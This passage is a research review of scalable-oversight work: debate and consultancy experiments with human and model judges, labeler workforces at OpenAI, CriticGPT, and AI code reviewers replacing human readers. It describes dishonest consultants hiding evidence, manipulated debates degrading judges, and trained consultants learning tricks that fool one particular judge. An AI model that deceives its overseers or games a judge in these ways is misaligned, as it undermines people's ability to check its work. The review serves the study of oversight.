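The comparison favors the models somewhat, since some rows set the best of eight models against a single expert. Recchia and colleagues note that several clinicians together might have done better on the medical questions. The baseline scores for GPQA Diamond Plus and TheoremQA come from o3 rather than a human. They measure how often o3, when told which solution was correct and which was flawed, agreed with the solutions' writers about where the first error was. The researchers still concluded that leading models performed at or above cautious estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. Lojban was the clearest exception, with every model except o3 scoring significantly below the human expert. The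 models tested were from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may have closed that gap.

FindTheFlaws therefore had from the start the problem that GPQA developed later, but its marked errors make it useful in a way that GPQA's answer key is not. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct GPQA solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying what was wrong. An experimenter with only an answer key would have rated the three about the same. The hardest items were arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model found the fault in 40% of them and the programmers in 26%, although the programmers disagreed with one another often enough that some of these items may be ambiguous.

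Recchia and colleagues suggest avoiding saturation by using models of different strength for each role. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model on several of the tasks, could act as judge, a middling model would be supervised, and the marked errors would determine who was right. This restores the sandwiching setup for as long as researchers keep an old, weak model available. It gives less evidence about whether people can supervise a model more capable than they are. The errors may also be unrepresentative, because an error inserted on request may differ from one that a deceptive model would choose.

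### GPQA in pairs

Wang and colleagues also relied on weak judges when they returned to GPQA in September 2026. They built GPQA-H, a companion to QuALITY-H, to run the same test of how training on debates about one question affects a judge's answers to a second. It has 101 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair come from the same narrow area of science. In one pair, the first question asks for the pH of a mixture of acids and a base, and the second asks for the heat released when other acids and the same base neutralize each other. The two questions need related chemistry, but the answer to one does not reveal the answer to the other.

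Before any training on debates, the small judges got 50% to 62% of the two-option questions right, when guessing would get 50%. The set was still very hard for these judges, even though the strongest models had come close to the maximum score on it.

As with QuALITY-H, Wang and colleagues trained judges on honest and on manipulated debates, then reworded each second question up to 100 times to test whether the judges had become less reliable. The 20-billion-parameter judge became less reliable on 40 of the 101 questions after training on manipulated debates, and on 35 after training on honest ones. The difference is small and so is the question set, and the frequent losses after honest debates show that much of the loss came from the training itself.

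Ordinary testing would have revealed more on GPQA-H than on QuALITY-H, where higher average accuracy hid the damage. On GPQA-H, two of the three judges were less accurate on the second questions after manipulated debates than after honest ones, which would have warned an experimenter who tracked that accuracy. Wang and colleagues suspect that hidden losses are worse when a judge has to absorb many details from one long text. Two GPQA questions share only a subject, a looser connection than a shared story.

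### Which sets keep their difficulty

GPQA's questions depend on facts and skills that models acquire as they improve, as do Carro and colleagues' items when models are the judges. QuALITY depends on a text hidden from the judge, which even a more capable judge cannot read. This suggests that improving the judge closes gaps in knowledge but not gaps in access to information.

GPQA-extractive is an exception. Like QuALITY, it withholds a text from the judge, but that text is an expert's explanation of chemistry, physics or biology that the judge may already know or be able to work out, so withholding it may not keep the questions difficult. In 2024 the judges were weak enough for the explanation to matter. A judge that answers 96% of GPQA's hardest questions correctly on its own would gain almost nothing from debaters who quote it. Kenton and colleagues noticed the same weakness in BoolQ,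 another of their hidden-text tasks, which consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. They thought models probably knew much more about those facts than about QuALITY's stories, which made the hidden article less necessary.

A question set stays difficult if the judge can get the answer only from the withheld material. An unfamiliar piece of fiction meets that condition until a model memorizes it, because expertise does not help with the answer. A scientific explanation does not meet it. The most durable sets are therefore the least informative about supervising a more expert system. Researchers who want to study a gap in ability have to keep replacing their tasks with harder ones, as the ARC-AGI-2 experiment did, or keep their judges small, as Wang and colleagues did.

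## Did later studies reuse the early human-judge set-ups?

Later researchers reused early judges' transcripts and verdicts and copied parts of the procedure. They did not rehire the judges, and the two main successor studies did not use the early judging software. The four best-documented studies of 2022 to 2024 each recruited judges from a different source: an online marketplace for small tasks, a data-labeling company, a university debate team and a platform that recruits workers by referral.

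### Judges working against the clock

Parrish and colleagues hired writers and judges for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The 14 writers were Upwork freelancers who read QuALITY stories and argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, adding one to three excerpts as evidence. About half the time, they had to defend the wrong answer. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and averaged $21.04 an hour.

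The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each could search the story for 90 seconds and then had 30 seconds to settle on an answer. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer. Parrish and colleagues chose this split to discourage guessing. A judge who got 65% right would make about $16.40 an hour.

Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments. Accuracy was lowest with the story alone and highest with the story and excerpts, so adding the arguments did not improve it. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, a quarter said they had mistrusted the arguments. Judges who reported reading the excerpts did better than those who skipped them, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

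Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers never answered each other. Their follow-up study added one round of rebuttal and also found no significant improvement. The time limit was another possible cause. Pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly identical results, though even 120 seconds may have been too short.

They released 2,944 arguments on 112 passages, along with the judges' decisions, and hoped that others would use them to train models to explain their answers. The later studies described below did not train on them, perhaps because the arguments had not helped judges.

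In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used a different set-up that let people chat freely with a language-model assistant before answering. They kept a time limit for the QuALITY questions, roughly following the earlier studies, but raised it to five minutes. They hired ten people through the company Surge AI, which also handled screening, training and pay. Five people worked on each of the two tasks, and every person answered the same 100 questions.

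Bowman and colleagues excluded a high scorer from the QuALITY group, as well as the one from the MMLU group. The person excluded from the QuALITY group got 89% without the assistant, against 49% for the other four. Both excluded participants had also beaten the model, so neither was really a non-expert. With the assistant, the remaining eight scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

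The exclusions follow from the logic of sandwiching, but the team made them after seeing the scores, and removing the best unaided readers makes the assistant look more useful. The exclusions also show a weakness of time limits, because a fast reader can find the answer in five minutes and the experimenter learns this only after hiring that person. The next study avoided this problem by hiding the story.

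### A debate team as judges

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, all employed by New York University during the study. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Everyone could both debate and judge. They earned an hourly wage that did not depend on their results, and leaderboards ranked them by average score in each role.

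The team built its own web platform for the study. Participants could log in at any time, but the researchers also set fixed weekly hours so that debaters could answer each other quickly. The platform hid participants' identities until a debate was over. It also held back each speech until both debaters had finished, because debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer and a judge might have noticed.

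Much of the procedure came out of pilots that began in autumn 2022. In early versions the judge only watched, and the debaters decided between themselves when to stop. These debates often ended too soon, with judges' basic confusions unaddressed, because honest debaters, who knew the story, overestimated how clearly they had made their case. The researchers therefore let judges ask questions and decide when to stop. The pilots also led to simultaneous opening statements, which kept the debater with the wrong answer from building a story around the other's case. The work took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, which Michael and colleagues attributed to the complexity of the design, engineering and logistics.

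Between February and August 2023, the researchers collected 413 debates and consultancies. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 instead of human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, with no detectable difference.

GPT-4 was a poor debater, quoting less than half as much new evidence per round as people did and often repeating itself. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

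The comparison with consultancy is flawed because the mix of judges, and their experience, differed between conditions: the team designed the consultancies only in June 2023 and added GPT-4 in July. After adjustment for who was judging, the gap between human debate and human consultancy remained significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

### How the judge's score worked

Michael and colleagues scored each judge with the formula

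S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times he or she chose to continue the debate. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. In the Ann Hartley debate described earlier, a judge might have scored as follows:

| What the judge does | p | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each answer 50% at the start and stops | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
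| Stops after the opening statements, 70% sure of the right answer | 0.70 | 0 | −0.51 |
| Continues twice and ends 95% sure of the right answer | 0.95 | 2 | −0.17 |
| Continues twice and ends 95% sure of the wrong answer | 0.05 | 2 | −4.42 |

The logarithm gives judges a reason to report their actual confidence. A judge who is 70% sure and reports 70% scores −0.88 on average. If the same judge reports 95%, the average drops to −1.35, because the large losses when wrong outweigh the small gains when right. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

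The second term subtracts 0.05 from the judge's score for each extra round. Michael and colleagues chose this value by considering a judge who is 90% sure. If that judge stops, the expected score is −0.47. If another round makes the judge 92% sure, the expected score is −0.40, or −0.45 after the penalty, so the round is worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if the judge became only 91% sure. The researchers expected the penalty to keep judges going until they were either very confident or unlikely to learn more.

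In practice, judges still stopped too early. Michael and colleagues suggested that the formula left out the time and effort of judging another round. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. Judges in those three conditions were right at least 74% of the time, but confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered their scores so much that the average judge would have scored better by declaring 50–50 at the start.

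### Thirty recruits and twenty-one judges

Khan and colleagues ran their human experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. They used models as debaters and needed people only as judges. They recruited 30 fluent English speakers through the platform Pareto, paid them $35 an hour throughout, and prepared them for two weeks on a platform the research team had built.

In the first week, recruits judged 24 practice questions about magazine articles, from QuALITY's easier subset, and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about stories without seeing the right answers. The researchers then removed recruits who were in the bottom quarter for agreement with the others, and those whose written explanations the researchers had rated low in quality. That left 21 judges.

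They screened recruits without the answer key because they wanted a method that would also work where no key exists. When they checked the key afterwards, ranking recruits by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement.

During training, the researchers showed recruits a score based on a quadratic rule, which is also proper. Recruits found it confusing, and many concluded that they should always claim maximum confidence, even though such a rule is meant to punish that. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence (so that answers given at 80% are right about 80% of the time), and had them play a calibration training game on the forecasting site Metaculus for one to two hours.

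Seven pilot experiments followed over five weeks, testing prompts, word limits and different debaters. The main experiment gave each judge 47 questions over four weeks. In all, the project collected 6,476 judgments and used more than a thousand hours of the judges' time, or over $35,000 in wages at $35 an hour.

Judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% unaided. They were equally accurate after debates whether they read a finished transcript or could ask questions between rounds, which surprised the researchers. Michael and colleagues had listed judges' questions as a probable reason why their debates worked when the earlier timed ones had not, and this result counts against that explanation.

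Pooling several judges' answers to the same question and weighting them by confidence helped much more, raising accuracy after debates to between 95% and 98%.

### The same experiment with model judges

Khan and colleagues also used language models as judges. GPT-4-Turbo, their strongest model judge, scored 76% after debates, 54% after consultancies and 48% with no help. Human judges did better than models under every procedure.

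Model judges were cheap enough that the researchers could vary the debaters' skill. In one method, a debater model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. In another, a model criticized a draft and the debater rewrote it. The researchers used these methods to produce 20 debaters of different strengths and ran a tournament among them. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the added skill helped debaters defending the right answer more than it helped their opponents. Verdicts became less accurate, however, when consultants were more persuasive.

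This helps explain the disappointing GPT-4 results from 2023. Michael and colleagues had guessed that their AI debaters were too weak, and that they might not have worked hard enough on the prompts. Khan and colleagues did that work and found the gap between debate and consultancy that the 2023 results lacked.

The human set-up needed changes to work with model judges, though. Model judges preferred longer arguments, changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. The researchers had to cap argument length, run each judgment in both answer orders, and rewrite the judge's instructions until it discounted unverified quotations. Human judges showed little position bias when they had a debate to read.

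### What each study inherited

The table sets out what each team took from the studies before it.

| Study | Judges | Software | Earlier transcripts or verdicts | Earlier procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Ten new people | An existing chat assistant | None | A time limit on reading |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | 19 new people | Newly built | None | Sandwiching, with people as the experts |
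| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 30 new recruits, 21 kept | Newly built | Human debates from 2023, in side experiments | Hidden story, consultancy, the 2023 findings on judges' errors |
| Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | A trained model | New training code | Debates and verdicts from both earlier studies | Hidden story, consultancy, prompts adapted from 2024 |

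Michael and colleagues released the code for their platform with their data, but Khan and colleagues built their own. Timing may be part of the reason, since Khan and colleagues started their first human experiment on 9 November 2023, the month Michael and colleagues published. The two groups were in contact, as each thanked members of the other in its acknowledgments, but they also needed different things from a platform. Michael and colleagues had to coordinate students who wrote speeches over days or weeks, while Khan and colleagues mostly showed judges text that a model had already written. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had no human judges, so they needed neither platform.

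The 2023 transcripts were more useful. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 as a judge on 569 examples from the human debates. The model improved when they trained it to give only the correct answer, but got worse when they trained it to imitate the judges' written reasoning. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few of the debates before it judged a new one raised its accuracy by about 6 points. They also trained GPT-3.5 as a debater on 1,063 arguments by winning debaters, but it lost to Claude 2.0. They had to shorten the stories to fit the model's short context window, which probably hurt its performance. They did not build their main experiments on any of these attempts.

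Arnesen and colleagues needed the old transcripts to train a judge. They wanted to train a debater by rewarding it for winning, which required a judge that could score thousands of debates and give sensible probabilities. The standard GPT-4-Turbo was unsuitable because its confidence was unreliable and it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though consultants are right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained it on the human verdicts from both earlier studies, which made it more accurate and better calibrated on debates outside its training data.

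They then trained the debater, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned from transcripts of the 2023 human debaters and of Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters, then debated copies of itself. Each time the model spoke in these later debates, the researchers had it write two alternative speeches, continued the debate to the end from each one, and recorded the judge's final confidence in the model's side. Training made the model more likely to give the higher-scoring speech.

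The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before the second stage. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points over the same training, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

Michael and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should keep judging new debates as the debaters improved, so that the model judge did not fall behind. Arnesen and colleagues reused earlier human verdicts but collected no new ones, and they never trained their judge on debates by the model it was scoring. This seems to have mattered more for consultancy than for debate. When they tried the trained models on an untrained judge, GPT-4o, the debaters that had done well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which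 suggests that they had learned tricks that worked mainly on the first judge.

### Testing the early explanations

Arnesen and colleagues' results also bear on Parrish and colleagues' 2022 explanation for their own failure, that the two sides never answered each other. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with a version where judges read two consultants' speeches side by side, one for each answer, neither written in response to the other. Judges were 75% accurate with these speeches and 77% accurate with debates. They were also as accurate after one-turn debates, which allowed no rebuttal, as after two-turn debates.

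If rebuttal adds so little, its absence is unlikely to be the main reason the 2022 judges got nothing from the arguments. Michael and colleagues suggested that a judge with 90 seconds to search the story may learn more from skimming it than from reading arguments about it. The later evidence fits this explanation better. Khan and colleagues' finding about judges' questions also supports it, since it suggests that the lack of such questions in the 2022 experiments was not the main reason either.

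However, the evidence on rebuttal comes from a small model that may have been bad at it. Rebuttal by skilled people may still help, since a lack of engagement between the debaters contributed to 21% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues' judges did best with excerpts and no arguments. This finding held up well when Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo. It judged more accurately from quotations alone than from quotations and arguments together, because any free text gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, reasoning that people find them easier to read and that real use of language models would include them. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

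### Was there ever a lasting pool of judges?

None of these studies reused another study's judges. Khan and colleagues came closest to a lasting pool, with 21 judges who worked over about ten weeks on the pilots, the main experiment and then a further test with weaker debaters. The New York University group's membership changed during its seven months as students' availability shifted between spring and summer. When Carro and colleagues used human judges again in 2026, they recruited members of the public.

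Each time a group of judges dispersed, later studies lost access to people with a known record. Michael and colleagues' two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and the top half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. A team that could have called these people back would have started with much better judges than it could count on finding through new recruitment.

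But a standing pool of judges would also have run out of questions. A judge who has heard a debate about a story knows something about that story, so both teams let each person judge only one question per story. Khan and colleagues found only 200 suitable questions under this rule. Their seven pilot experiments used 144 and the main experiment used 47, so the experienced judges had few questions left. Model judges do not remember earlier debates, so the same researchers could reuse 400 questions with them. New human judges could also have judged the questions that earlier judges had seen, so turnover was less wasteful than it looks.

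Some of the judges' skill was also tied to the debaters they faced. Michael and colleagues held regular sessions in which participants reviewed debates that had gone wrong, and they published the resulting advice. To catch a GPT-4 consultant, for example, judges learned to ask for a summary of the whole story, because the model would often give away the right answer, or to threaten to vote against it unless it replied only with quotations. These tricks may be useless against the next generation of models. Other advice should last longer, such as asking a consultant for evidence against the opposing answer, which makes lying harder than asking for evidence for the consultant's own answer.

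The group of experienced judges that lasted longest was probably the researchers themselves. Six people who wrote the 2023 study also debated and judged in it, including Julian Michael and David Rein, who later worked with Samuel Arnesen on the 2024 training study.

### Screening and judges' mistakes

The three teams that hired judges for sandwiching experiments between 2022 and 2024 screened them differently. Bowman and colleagues removed the best performers to keep the group inexpert, Khan and colleagues removed the weakest to keep it reliable, and Michael and colleagues hired people who were already good at argument. We therefore can't learn much about which procedure was better by comparing 88% accuracy in one study with 84% in another, because the judges differed as well as the debaters.

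Screening judges by their agreement with the majority is the method most worth copying, because it needs no answer key. It works if most judges are usually right, as they were on these questions, because a judge who disagrees with the majority is then probably wrong. But if a skilled deceiver fools most of the judges, the screening would remove the few who saw through the deception.

The two later human studies also analyzed every wrong verdict. Khan and colleagues sorted mistakes using many of Michael and colleagues' labels, several word for word. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts to which each mistake contributed. A verdict can have more than one cause.

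| Mistake | Debates: Michael and colleagues | Debates: Khan and colleagues | Consultancies: Michael and colleagues | Consultancies: Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| The judge missed a clear point | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| The judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible | 8% | Not possible |
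| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | – | 52% | 74% |

The 2023 percentages are based on only about two dozen wrong verdicts of each kind, so small differences mean little. Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong verdicts in total.

Stopping too early is the only mistake that a later team deliberately designed its study to prevent. Michael and colleagues had suggested making judges wait at least one more round after the first, or after a change of mind. Khan and colleagues fixed every debate at three rounds, partly to prevent early stopping and partly because a debater needs at least three to make a case, attack the opponent's case and answer the reply. Of the 16 judges who gave feedback, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and seven wanted more than three rounds.

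Nobody solved the problem of consultants hiding evidence. Judges knew to press for it, and the 2023 group had worked out tactics, such as asking for passages from the beginning and end of the story or for the text around a quotation. In half of Khan and colleagues' consultancy conditions, human judges could not use these tactics because a model had asked the questions in advance. In the other half, judges asked the questions themselves but were still less accurate than after debates. When a consultant presents no evidence against its own answer, the judge cannot tell whether the consultant is honest or hiding something.

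The teams differed on whether judges should learn from their mistakes during the experiment. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate, to see how well people could do at their best. Khan and colleagues stopped doing this once training was over, to keep learning from affecting the results. This choice affects how far the findings apply, because a person supervising a model that knows more than any expert will have no one to tell them when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a working system might not have such feedback.

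## Did labs keep their contractor and labelling operations for oversight research?

The university groups lost their judges whenever a study ended, partly because they lacked the steady work that a company training language models on human feedback can offer. OpenAI kept many of the labelers (paid workers who write or rate text) from its 2020 summarization project for another project in 2021. By 2024 its oversight researchers were using the contractors who trained ChatGPT. OpenAI kept this workforce mainly because it needed the workers to build a product.

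### Summaries of Reddit posts, then of whole books

Cotra used the 2020 project as her worked example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had labelers read a Reddit post and two summaries and choose the better summary. The team trained a reward model to predict those choices, then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. An earlier OpenAI project had gone wrong because its labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were poor.

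Much of the 2020 effort therefore went into the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues hired them through Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge, and thanked 36 of them by name. New recruits did paid practice on a shared set of comparisons, and for some they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It also ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes met with labelers on video calls to discuss disagreements. Labelers wrote down how they interpreted a summary before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it.

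The labeling took thousands of hours and produced 64,832 comparisons, which OpenAI released. On a sample that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length.

Filtering the labelers' work after it was collected did not help. The reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from high-confidence ones, but it still did better with them than without them, and there was no benefit from leaving out workers who often disagreed with the researchers. Training the labelers does seem to have helped, so the evidence here gives mixed support to Cotra's claim that the details of managing raters matter.

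A year later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues took on a task that was much harder to supervise, summarizing whole books (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. The team divided each book into about 200 short passages and had a model summarize each one. The model then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this until it had a summary of the whole book. Labelers compared each summary only with the text it directly condensed, so they never had to read the book.

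Wu and colleagues' project is the clearest case of direct workforce reuse in this line of research. They used "many of the same labelers" as the 2020 project, trained them in a similar way and adopted its quality-control techniques. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they gave out work through a custom website with a different display for each kind of task.

Some lessons also carried over. In 2020, labelers' preference for longer summaries had complicated the results. Wu and colleagues therefore asked labelers how well a summary used its length, and found that length then made no significant difference. They also listed their own mistakes, one of which was letting labelers work through consecutive passages in one sitting. This practice saved time, but it complicated the team's software and let labelers see more of the book than the model had.

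The team collected about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. In the same number of hours, labelers could have written at most 2,000 summaries of whole books. For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020. They gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but on average the model's summaries were far worse than human-written ones. Judging each part separately also let errors through. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, which lacked the wider context, described it as a marriage proposal.

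### Critiques and step-by-step labels

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in answers to questions about a text. OpenAI hired the labelers as hourly contractors and sent them instructions over the messaging service Slack, as it had for the book project. The paper's description of these workers does not mention earlier projects, so it is unclear how many had stayed on. The 2022 labelers sorted flaws into coverage, accuracy, coherence and "other", categories that resemble earlier rating criteria. Labelers in 2020 had scored summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and Wu and colleagues kept all three and added abstraction.

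The main task required about 17,000 critiques and 47,000 judgments of whether a critique was helpful. Labelers who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those working alone. To check that they weren't just accepting bad suggestions, the team had some labelers write misleading answers with a hard-to-spot flaw and record the flaw. Other labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. OpenAI released this data as well.

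In 2023 Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* with PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Labelers marked each step as correct, incorrect or unclear. The team trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose the best of many attempts at each problem. It chose a correct attempt for 78% of test problems, against 72% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. Lightman and colleagues thanked Scale AI's team and the labelers for creating the data, so OpenAI had returned to one of its 2020 vendors. The work was different, though, because judging a step in a mathematics solution takes different skills from judging a summary of a Reddit post.

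### A workforce that ChatGPT paid for

By then the summarization procedure had become the basis of a product. OpenAI described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in March 2022. It learned from human comparisons in much the same way as the 2020 summarizer, and its contractors also came from Upwork and Scale AI. Several of the researchers who worked on it, including Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, had worked on the summarization projects.

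McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) could start from ChatGPT's labelling operation when they built the code critic described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their model, CriticGPT, reads a question and an answer containing code, then comments on particular lines. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only in a certain folder. CriticGPT pointed out that the function checked only the start of the file's path, so a user could get around the check with a similarly named folder.

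The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Almost all the questions and answers came from ChatGPT's training pipeline, and the reward model learned partly from ChatGPT's comparison data. Oversight researchers had built their own labeling operation in 2020, but four years later they relied on the one used for ChatGPT, a commercial product.

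They did take the basic method from Saunders and colleagues, whose work they named as their closest predecessor. They also relied on a technique that resembles the misleading answers of 2022. It worked as follows:

1. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written to add a subtle bug, then explained the bug as if in a code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team did not strictly enforce this.
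3. The same contractor ranked several model-written critiques alongside his or her own description of the bug.
4. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the critic to score highly with it.

Planting bugs mattered because contractors who knew what was wrong could tell which critique had found it. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good. Collecting the data took several months, but McAleese and colleagues estimated, by a rough extrapolation, that matching their trained critic with a bigger model alone would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in the first stage of training.

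On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by other contractors 63% of the time. Contractors working with the model wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that the human reviewers were not the best available. The reviewers made fewer comments than the model, and some didn't know the programming libraries involved.

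McAleese and colleagues called the early debate experiments on short stories "invaluable" for scalable oversight research, but argued that methods now had to be shown to work in more realistic settings. They used neither the stories nor the judges from those experiments.

| Study | Labelers | Size of the effort | What came from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | 64,832 comparisons | Lessons from a 2019 project |
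| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | Many of the same people | About 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons | Labelers, training, quality control and rating criteria |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Hourly contractors | About 17,000 critiques and 47,000 judgments of helpfulness | Rating criteria |
| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | Contractors through Scale AI | About 800,000 step labels | A vendor from 2020 |
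| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | Contractors who trained ChatGPT | Several months of collection | The 2022 critique method, plus ChatGPT's workforce and data |

### What kept the vendors in business

Scale AI began in 2016 by labeling images for self-driving car companies and was already selling labeling services when OpenAI's summarization team needed them. Its competitor Surge AI had closer ties to oversight research, since its founder, Edwin Chen, co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching study with Bowman and colleagues.

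But even the largest human-judge study, by Khan and colleagues, needed only tens of thousands of dollars' worth of judges' time. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge had taken in over $1 billion in 2024, more than Scale. Surge's customers included the companies training the leading models, and their demand for training data drove the growth of both firms. Spending on oversight research was far too small to sustain the labs' relationships with these firms, though the research benefited from them. This fits Cotra's expectation that companies would pay for good raters without any special push.

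It also exposed researchers to decisions made for business reasons. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end its work with the company. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was winding down its work with Scale and had begun before the deal. AI companies had reason to worry because the tasks and instructions they send to a labeling firm can reveal what they are trying to teach their models.

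An oversight team that relied on Scale for experienced labelers could have lost them in such a split, even if the collaboration was going well. The deal did not affect the 800,000 labels that Scale's workers had already produced for PRM800K, because anyone could download them.

### Did the methods reach production?

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, meaning in its regular work of training and building models rather than in experiments. They saw progress only in limited scenarios, and gave Kenton and colleagues' 2024 debate study as the example.

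The claim looks right for debate but is harder to judge for OpenAI's work on critiques. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was beginning to integrate similar models into its labeling pipeline, so that critics would help the people rating ChatGPT's answers. This is close to what scalable oversight researchers had proposed. However, the work was just starting, and the announcement does not show how widely OpenAI used the critics or whether they improved its models.

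The CriticGPT study gives some reason to think they could have been useful. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first labeler had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second labelers without a critique rated such answers similarly badly only 6% of the time. Most of these examples did not involve code, even though the critic had trained mainly on it. But the team never tested whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better model, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They also warned that critics could introduce consistent errors into the ratings.

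Code review provides stronger evidence of use. In September 2025 OpenAI said that its coding agent, Codex, reviewed the vast majority of changes its staff proposed to the company's code and caught hundreds of problems a day. In December 2025 OpenAI's alignment researchers published a post presenting this reviewer as a safety measure for a time when models write more code than people can check. Like the CriticGPT team, they had to decide how many false alarms to accept in return for catching more bugs.

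This is a documented case of a company using a model to help people check other models' work, so the claim by Bodkin and colleagues seems too strong if critique counts as a scalable oversight protocol. Whether CriticGPT led to the reviewer is less clear. Any company selling a coding agent has a commercial reason to build a reviewer, and Codex's can read a whole codebase and run tests, while CriticGPT was given short extracts. OpenAI might well have built the reviewer without the earlier research.

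It is also unclear whether automatic review still helps people to judge. McAleese and colleagues wanted critics to make human raters more accurate, but Bodkin and colleagues describe a workplace where people are reading less. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", wrote that staff had little choice but to have one copy of the model GPT-6 Astra read another's output. The creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has described a similar stage of adoption, in which automatic reviews act as a safeguard and people step in only for exceptions.

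In these cases a model replaces the human reader. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving code without understanding it is meaningless, and propose that independent auditors question staff about their work without letting them use AI. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much research their models do, but none that measure whether staff understand the results. A model that catches hundreds of bugs a day may be very useful and still leave nobody able to tell whether its reviews are right.

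### Labels that last and workers who leave

PRM800K shows how long published labels can remain useful. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for training models to reason, used it with two other datasets to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. People outside OpenAI could reuse the labels directly, without finding, training or paying anyone who had worked on the original project.

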